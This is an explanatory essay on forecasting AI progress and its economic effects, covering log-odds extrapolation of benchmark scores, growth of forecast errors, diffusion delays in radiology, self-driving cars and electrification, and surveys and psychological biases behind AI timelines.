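When a score rises from 2% to 4%, the odds roughly double, from 2:98 to 4:96, and the log-odds rise by 0.71. When a score rises from 50% to 67%, the odds go from 1:1 to about 2:1, and the log-odds again rise by 0.71, though the score has risen 17 percentage points instead of 2. The adoption curve above becomes a straight line in log-odds, rising by 0.6 a year.

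Suppose the best score on a new benchmark was 2% a year ago and is 4% now. Three ways of extending this give very different forecasts:

| Years from now | Adding 2 points a year | Doubling every year | Equal steps in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% | 26% |
| 5 | 14% | 128% | 60% |
| 8 | 20% | 1,024% | 93% |

Forecasts of how AI will perform on a benchmark next year are so close that the choice of forecasting method hardly seems to matter. For five years out, one forecaster expects AI to solve almost none of the benchmark, while another expects it to solve most of it.

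Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his early forecasts on the LEAP panel were too low partly because he hadn't fully taken in that a system going from 2% to 4% has made as much progress as one going from 10% to 20%, and far more than one going from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, these gains are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20 respectively, so his comparison is about right. Doublings can't measure progress at higher scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

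Extending a straight line causes the opposite error near the top of the scale. In the example, equal steps in log-odds take the score from 42% to 60% between years 4 and 5. Someone who expects the same gain in percentage points each year will forecast 77% and then 95%, while the log-odds forecast is 75% and then 86%. A forecaster who always thinks in points will therefore underestimate progress on new benchmarks and overestimate it on those where scores are already high.

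Log-odds also have problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that guesses gets about 25%, so the forecaster has to correct for guessing first. Mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Low scores are also noisy. On a benchmark of 300 problems, a score of 2% means six correct answers, and the standard error from chance alone is about 0.4 in log-odds. That is more than half of the 0.71 step in the example, so two early scores are weak evidence for a forecast five years ahead, even on the right scale.

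### How errors grow even when the trend is right

A forecaster who picks the right shape for a trend will still make larger errors further ahead. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much larger, using the costs of 53 technologies ranging from transistors to milk production. For each forecast, they chose a past date, averaged the five preceding yearly changes in cost, extended that average forward, and compared the result with the actual costs. Because each forecast needed only five yearly changes, they could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

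In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers the whole future path. With *m* past yearly changes to learn from, the average squared error of a forecast *t* years ahead is:

E = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m)

Here *E* is in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, and *m* must be more than 3. The *t* in the brackets comes from the shocks, which accumulate each year. The *t*²/*m* comes from uncertainty about the trend. An error in the estimated yearly change makes the forecast off by *t* times as much, and squaring this gives *t*². This term is divided by *m* because a longer record improves the estimate. The fraction at the front accounts for estimating the size of the shocks from the same record.

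Farmer and Lafond's data for solar panels cover 33 yearly changes in price. The logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.10 a year (about 10%), with shocks that had a standard deviation of 0.15. One year ahead, *E* is 32/30 × (1 + 1/33), or about 1.1. The typical error is 0.15 times the square root of *E*, which is 0.16. Ten years ahead, *E* is 32/30 × (10 + 100/33), or about 13.9, and the typical error is 0.56. A forecast of next year's price will typically be off by a factor of about 1.17, and a ten-year forecast by a factor of about 1.75.

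The expected fall in the price of solar panels grows faster with the time horizon than the typical forecast error does. Over one year, the trend lowers the logarithm of the price by 0.10, less than the typical error of 0.16. Over ten years, the fall is 1.0, more than the typical error of 0.56. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that panels will be cheaper in ten years than that they will be cheaper next year, even though the price in ten years is much harder to predict. Using a fuller version of the model, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

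The average squared errors of real forecasts were about twice as large as the simple formula predicted, apparently because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this tendency to the model, it matched the errors well at nearly every forecast horizon. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its yearly deviations from its trend were about as large as the yearly trend itself.

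When the record is short, most of the long-range error comes from uncertainty about the trend. The two terms in the brackets are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record, and the trend term is larger for longer forecasts. A yearly record from 2019 to 2025, like the one behind METR's early estimates of task length, contains six changes. For a forecast 24 years ahead, the shocks contribute 24 and the uncertain trend contributes 96. Measuring more often within the same six years wouldn't help much, because in this model the estimated trend depends only on the first and last points. The formula comes from work on product costs, so it may not fit AI capabilities closely, but extending a six-year trend for 24 years is difficult whatever the exact numbers are.

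Knowing more about what drives a trend may improve forecasts only slightly. Engineers often link a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far, on the theory that producers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on this link were only slightly more accurate than simple time trends. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

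Farmer and Lafond also found no significant bias in their forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress was somewhat slower than the trend predicted, though few of the technologies had records long enough to test this. These were mechanical forecasts of cost, so they don't test Amara's claim about how people judge a technology's effects. But using Amara's law to justify predicting faster long-range progress would have made the forecasts less accurate.

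## The delay between what AI can do and what it changes

Cost curves and benchmark scores describe the technology itself. Its effects on jobs and economic output come later, sometimes by decades, so a forecaster who predicts the technology correctly can still be badly wrong about its effects.

Several things have to happen before a new AI capability changes national statistics. A company has to build a product that works reliably enough to sell. People have to start using it, and firms have to reorganize work around it. Finally, the result has to be something statisticians count as output.

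### What holds up each step

Whether a capability becomes a product often depends on its reliability. A system that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 95% of the time. The difference hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it may determine whether anyone can leave the system unsupervised. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things leading systems still struggled with.

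Adoption looks fast or slow depending on what one counts. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But this figure includes occasional users. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change removed much of this barrier to use.

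Even after software developers adopt AI tools, the amount of code they write can grow much more than the number of releases they put out. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases.

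People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this effort. Their estimate of the "elasticity of substitution" is 0.25, where zero would mean that code and human effort can't replace each other at all. A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows what this implies. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort spent on review and release, both starting at 1 and counting equally:

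output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises to 2.8 times its old level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by 26%. Almost all of the possible gain has already happened, and any more has to come from speeding up the human part. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

Part of the gap may be temporary. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later, and that autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use. But the gains shrink again after release. Three of the four large app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied had more new apps, but they found no increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

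### One belief, two dates

People who agree about AI can give very different forecasts if some are predicting what AI will be able to do and others what it will change. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one reader gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. While trying to turn this into a bet, another reader calculated that the original claims implied only a one-in-sixteen chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. Both forecasts follow from the same beliefs, though the first makes imminent upheaval sound much more likely.

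This delay matters most for forecasts about near dates. Suppose a capability has a 10% chance of arriving each year from 2027, and its economic effects follow exactly ten years later. By the end of 2030, the chance of the capability is 34% and the chance of the effects is zero. By the end of 2050, the chances are 92% and 77%. Someone who forgets the delay will be far too optimistic about the economy in 2030 but only somewhat too optimistic about 2050. This could explain why people overestimate a technology's short-run effects, which is the first half of Amara's law. It doesn't explain why they would underestimate the long-run effects, unless early disappointment leads them to give up on the technology.

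### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The forecast had some basis, since neural networks had recently matched people at sorting everyday photographs. Within weeks of the talk, Google researchers published a system that detected diabetic eye disease about as well as ophthalmologists. A year later a Stanford system, CheXNet, beat the average of four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

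Even the ten-year deadline has now passed, and hospitals still struggle to hire enough radiologists. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. By then the US regulator had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but most look for a few specific conditions on one kind of scan. Hospitals typically use them to flag urgent cases or check a radiologist's reading, and a doctor remains responsible for the report.

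Reading images is also only part of the job. When researchers observed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, interpretation took about 36% of their time. If AI did all of that work instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients, and hospitals might respond by ordering more scans. Hinton said in 2025 that his prediction had been too broad and was only about image analysis. If it covered only image analysis, it was a forecast about what AI could do, but his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI would also reduce the need for them. Doctors who started training in 2016 finished at about the time radiologists were predicted to become unnecessary.

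Self-driving cars were delayed at an earlier stage. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most of its rides within five years. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, drove about 636,000 miles on California's public roads that year, and its safety drivers took over or the system handed back control 124 times, about once every 5,100 miles. An ordinary American motorist takes more than four months to drive that far, but a busy taxi does it in a few weeks, and a taxi with an empty driver's seat has nobody to take over. Prospect magazine attributes the long delay to the many unusual situations that arise on the road.

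In 2021, the deadline in Zimmer's forecast, Waymo's driverless service covered only some suburbs of Phoenix, and Lyft sold its own self-driving unit to Toyota. In February 2026, Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Lyft provided about 16 million a week in 2024, nearly all with human drivers. Self-driving taxis are a real business, but they are still far from providing most rides.

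The two forecasts failed for different reasons. AI was soon able to read some scans well, but this replaced too little of a radiologist's work. The self-driving forecast failed mainly because the cars weren't yet reliable, and their use grew quickly once they were. Both forecasts are famous because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often short-range forecasts of this kind go wrong.

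### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little sign that electricity had made businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's account of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Steam-powered factories depended on one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Engineers stacked the floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed.

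Replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor left most of this arrangement in place. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, because factories could then spread out over a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the shift to 1880–1930 and finds that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labor and capital. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930, according to *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025). Productivity growth in manufacturing picked up markedly only after the First World War, nearly four decades after the first generating stations.

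Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that official statistics at first make a new technology look worse than it is, and later make it look better than it is, because firms have to invest in things the accounts mostly miss, such as new procedures and staff training.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. To prepare for a new technology, it moves ten of them to redesigning the work for three years. The factory now makes 90 units a year with the same number of workers, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but the accounts don't count it as output. When the ten workers finish, they return to making goods, and the new methods raise production to 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units per worker. This overstates the improvement, because part of the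 120 units is a return on three years of redesign that the accounts never recorded as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this correction to computer hardware and software in the United States. By the end of 2017, their corrected figure for total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital inputs) was 15.9% higher than the official one. If that gap took 30 years to build up, the official figures understated annual growth by about half a percentage point, which is a lot when annual growth is often around 1%.

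Electrification is a better example of the delay than of the measurement problem. Much of the money went into motors and new buildings, which accountants do count. Owners also had good reason to keep an old factory until it wore out, and that delay would remain even if the statistics were corrected.

The J-curve is also hard to use in a forecast. Weak productivity figures could mean that firms are investing in ways nobody measures, or that the technology isn't doing much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Both interpretations fit that figure, even though AI companies' revenue has exceeded forecasts. Direct evidence of how much time firms spend redesigning work around AI would help to distinguish between the two interpretations.

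### Does diffusion set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will follow the same slow pattern as electricity. They expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly, because their argument is about the later steps in the chain from capabilities to what they change. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view.

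Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from what AI can do to what it changes into four stages. Narayanan's slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates them with software: language models are the new method, an AI code editor is a product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, organizations and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this stage to be the least predictable, because it often requires many people to act together. US air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite clear drawbacks. They also find that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are rarely the ones that slow the job down, because earlier software has already sped up the easy parts.

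This view leads Narayanan and Kapoor to predict that the world in 2027 will be much like it was in 2025. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think that depends on choices people haven't made yet. They are therefore more willing to make forecasts about the near future, where their theory predicts little change, and seeing little change by 2027 would be only weak evidence for the theory.

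The main reply is that AI could speed up the chain. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will overturn most assumptions about what AI can't do. Such systems might make products reliable much sooner and do much of the work of fitting them into businesses. New companies could also organize around AI from the start, without changing old habits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the most important limits lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

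How much AI can shorten the delay depends on which step is slow. Self-improving AI might well have made self-driving cars reliable in less than ten years. It's harder to see how it would persuade a legislature to change the rules on who may sign a medical report, or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Forecasting AI's effects by 2035 therefore requires judging, for each industry, how much of the delay is technical.

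### What economists expect by 2030 and 2050

For the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people about the technology and the economy separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location between those who took part and those who didn't.

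Respondents forecast US economic growth over two periods, the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. They then forecast it again assuming rapid AI progress, meaning that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2030, if AI progress is rapid | By 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
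|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Growth averaged about 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, so the economists' overall forecast barely departs from the recent past. Yet they gave a 61% chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid. (As in the LEAP survey, the question asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose, so this may partly be a forecast of other people's opinions.)

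The two answers fit together, because economists expect modest effects even from very capable AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that they forecast 2% growth in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 2.8% if it is moderate. Weighting all three scenarios by the chances economists gave them (39% slow, 47% moderate and 14% rapid) produces 2.6%, close to their overall forecast. Even if rapid progress were certain, their growth forecast for 2050 would be only one percentage point higher. Faster growth adds up over time, though, and Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

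When economists explained why growth would stay modest, they most often mentioned slow and uneven diffusion, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. But a delay alone doesn't explain their forecasts well. If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 and its benefits take decades to arrive, growth should be much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s. The economists' median forecast rises by 0.2 percentage points between those periods, while the AI experts' rises by 1.6. The economists may also expect lasting limits, since they mentioned an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. Another possibility is that they started from the usual growth rate for both periods and adjusted it only a little.

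Economists were much less sure about the rapid scenario than their median forecasts suggest. In that scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. Expectations about work changed more than those about growth. Economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 58.3% in 2050, and to 55% if AI progress is rapid.

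### What forecasters expect from faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on whether AI could speed up its own development, and what would follow if it did. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting took part, along with ten superforecasters. With so few people, one or two different answers could move the medians a lot.

The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines greater computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and an algorithm that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among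 experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, so most of the disagreement disappeared.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but didn't close the gap.

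Karger and colleagues found something similar in their larger survey. People disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. In the pilot, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, and expected enormous changes in energy use to follow. The superforecasters were divided on that interpretation, and thought physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent the extreme outcomes anyway.

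## Psychological distance, planning errors and the interests of forecasters

Disagreements like the one in METR's pilot survey may partly reflect who is making the forecast. Psychologists have theories that could explain this, but they developed them by studying students' essays and everyday plans, so the theories are more convincing here if the same effects have also been found in forecasts about AI.

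### Picturing the near and the distant future

According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people picture distant events abstractly, in terms of their purpose, and near events concretely, including the steps and obstacles. For example, someone who is moving house thinks about a fresh start a year ahead and about packing boxes the day before.

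In an experiment published in 1998, Liberman and Trope had students describe activities such as reading a science fiction book. Students who imagined doing an activity the next day tended to describe the mechanics, such as turning pages. Those who imagined doing it a year later more often mentioned a purpose, such as broadening their horizons. In 2015, Soderberg and colleagues pooled 267 experiments on distance in time and other kinds of psychological distance. On average, people thought more abstractly about distant things, by a little under half a standard deviation. This means the typical participant thinking about something distant thought more abstractly than about 68% of those thinking about something near.

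Later work made the effect look smaller. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the pooled experiments, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that the average effect had been substantially overestimated. In a large preregistered experiment, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) found that a more distant date made people think more abstractly, but the effect was modest.

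If the theory applies to AI, a forecaster thinking about next year will picture unreliable agents and hesitant customers, while one thinking about 2050 will picture intelligent machines in general. Near forecasts should therefore be cautious and distant ones bold. The LEAP experts' forecasts of task length showed the opposite pattern. They expected the trend to continue through December 2026 and slow sharply afterwards. This doesn't refute the theory, because the abstract idea behind a distant forecast could just as easily be that new technologies take decades to arrive. But since the theory is compatible with both patterns, it can't explain why the experts' forecasts followed this one.

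A proper test of whether construal level theory applies to AI forecasts would randomly assign forecasters to a near or a distant date, have them write down their reasons, and count the obstacles they mention. Nobody seems to have done this, so the theory remains an explanation borrowed from other fields.

### Forecasting one's own project

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, even when similar work has run late before. Its best-known demonstration comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), who asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5, and only about 30% finished by their predicted date. Even when asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 48.6 days, about a week less than they took.

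In further experiments, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting. The students talked mostly about how the work would go and rarely about how long earlier work had taken. The optimistic bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the current prediction, and also when people predicted someone else's finishing time. These observers made more use of the other person's past record and on average predicted too late a date.

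The planning fallacy is therefore a theory about the people doing the work. It could make the head of an AI company too optimistic about the company's next system, but it gives no reason to expect the same error from an economist or a superforecaster. The experiments with observers suggest that outsiders might even give dates that are too late. Some company leaders give much earlier dates for human-level AI than most researchers, but their inside knowledge and what they stand to gain from early dates could also explain that.

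Anthropic's official forecast shows what a plan-like prediction of AI requires. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* worked backwards from a finished system in March 2027 to the steps needed first. AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026 and about five times as productive by September, then do practically all research engineering itself by December. The post gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required much faster progress than existing trends implied.

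Anthropic hadn't published such a sequence, and its wording left it unclear whether it meant a 50% chance or something lower. Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making an official forecast at all, which it believed no other AI company had done. A single forecast, even if wrong, can't show that AI developers suffer from the planning fallacy. Testing for that would require comparing many dated forecasts by laboratories about their own systems with outsiders' forecasts about the same systems.

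The comparison with a thesis is also limited, because a student knows what a finished thesis looks like and roughly what remains to be done. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress that needs only hard work and money from progress that needs new ideas. People predict the first kind fairly well, at least when they aren't directly involved in the project. Nobody can reliably predict the second, and a forecaster who assumes that human-level AI needs only hard work has to show that it needs no new ideas.

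### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 gave 2010 as the date. Such forecasts led to a joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. The cynical explanation is that 20 years is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that no one will check the forecast during the forecaster's career.

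Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke on a collection of 257 AI predictions that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of the 62 dated predictions labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 dated predictions that had already failed had a similar spread.

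Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly here, since expertise develops best when people quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasters get that feedback when they predict benchmark scores a year ahead, but may never get it when they predict human-level AI. Experts and non-experts did not appear to differ, which seemed to confirm Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion.

But that comparison rested on a spreadsheet mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the column that they took to identify experts almost certainly recorded how each prediction had been justified. A prediction counted as "expert" if it relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Five people, including Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted a cleaned-up version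 of the data by occupation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although they are tiny. There were only 13 AGI researchers, so the 54% represents seven people. Even in the original figures, about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the supposedly universal range.

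The way the researchers gathered and coded the predictions also causes problems. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, entries collected in a biased way and predictions about other things cut the 95 predictions to 65. Using the midpoints of ranges could also place "in about 100 years" and "within 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. The predictions come mainly from people who chose to speak in public. When AI Impacts compared them with similar people who had answered surveys, the survey dates were about a decade later.

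Selection matters most for the early years, which the joke depends on. The cleaned data contain only six predictions from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed about ten times that many computer scientists, and most of them apparently thought it would take more than 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction. The bold forecasts that people now quote against the field may never have been its typical opinion.

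Forecasts that always put AI the same number of years away aren't necessarily biased, either. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will put the median date about 23 years away, and will do the same 20 years later if they still believe the 3%. Each year without human-level AI should reduce their confidence in that estimate, but only slowly, because even if it's right, there is a 16% chance of 60 years without success.

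Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 don't support a fixed distance. Anthropic forecast a date less than two years away. The Redwood Research post was sceptical of that date but still considered AI at least as capable more likely than not within ten years. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Expert surveys still produce dates in the old range. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put HLMI 24 years away, and LEAP's conditional median of 2050 was also 24 years away. But the AI Impacts figure was 45 years in 2016 and 38 in 2022, so it has only recently fallen into that range. At most, people who volunteered predictions once had a loose tendency to choose dates about two decades away.

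### Breakthroughs within a lifetime

A related claim is that people expect wonderful technologies to arrive just in time for them to benefit. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that every predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn 70. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this observation into the "Maes-Garreau law" on his site The Technium, naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes.

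Maes didn't keep the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, so nobody can check the original finding. Armstrong and Sotala looked for the pattern in 55 forecasts of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Kelly's wording is weaker than the version they tested, since a date 30 years before the forecaster's death also falls within a lifetime. A 35-year-old who expects AI in 20 years would fit his law even without wishful thinking. Older forecasters provide a better test. If people chose dates to suit their own lifespans, older forecasters would expect AI sooner, and age would have a strong negative correlation with the predicted wait. In the AI Impacts data the correlation is −0.017, which is practically zero.

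This is one of the few psychological claims that researchers have tested directly on AI forecasts, and it failed the test. The test used the same flawed collection of data, but the predicted effect was large enough that even poor data should have shown some trace of it. AI Impacts suggests that the law may still hold for mind uploading, which would offer a more direct escape from death. Wishful thinking about AI could also take other forms. Researchers could, for example, check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

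### Who gains from which date

Forecasters may also choose dates that serve their interests. A company leader who says that human-level AI is two years away gives investors a reason to invest now and engineers a reason to join. An academic has less to gain from predicting an early date and could look foolish if the prediction is wrong. Predicting 2070 poses little risk to the academic's reputation, because they will have retired by then.

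Explanations based on forecasters' interests can account for any date. An early date attracts money, a date 20 years off makes research seem relevant without much risk, and a distant date is safe. The cynical explanation of the 20-year pattern relies on forecasts being safe from an early check, but people now giving dates one to four years away have given up that protection. To show that interests influence forecasts, researchers have to compare people who have different interests but otherwise know much the same things.

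The available comparisons don't show whether forecasters' interests affect their predictions. Among predictions made since 2000 in the cleaned MIRI data, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts (2015) found gaps between the two groups ranging from about five years to at least sixty. AGI researchers have an interest in convincing others that their goal is achievable. But people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose a career working on it, which would produce the same gap even if nobody's interests affected their answers.

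Public statements are also subject to selection, because people with surprising views have more reason to publish them. The difference of about a decade between public statements and surveys fits this, although only about half of the surveys that AI Impacts examined gave later dates than expected, and the rest roughly matched expectations. So there is some evidence that selection affects AI forecasts, but the claim that money or reputation changes what an individual forecaster believes about AI is still mostly inferred from other fields, where financial interests are known to affect judgment.

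Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their RAND review, under the direction of human researchers.) Independence would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but an independent institute could still attract staff who already believe that AI is, or is not, about to change everything.

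### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

The largest comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from Anthropic. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. According to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the samples were 1,334 staff from all departments and 10,980 adults from an online panel, weighted to resemble the US population.

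The survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 91% among staff and 39% among the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

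The staff's optimism may reflect their financial interest in AI, and the agreement about current abilities doesn't rule that out. Exaggerating what AI can do today would be easy to expose, so a forecaster with a financial interest would have more room to exaggerate about 2030. But the staff also differ from the public in what they see at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public.

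Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was almost equally strong in both groups. The result fits experience better than salesmanship as an explanation for the staff's expectations, since staff who were mainly trying to make AI sound attractive would have had reason to play down the connection. Still, someone can be frank about unemployment and wrong about the speed of progress, and belief in a very powerful technology may itself benefit the company that makes it.

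The size of the gap depends partly on how and when the surveys were done. The public percentages exclude people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of respondents, depending on the question. Staff didn't have that option, though they could skip questions. When the polling firm repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

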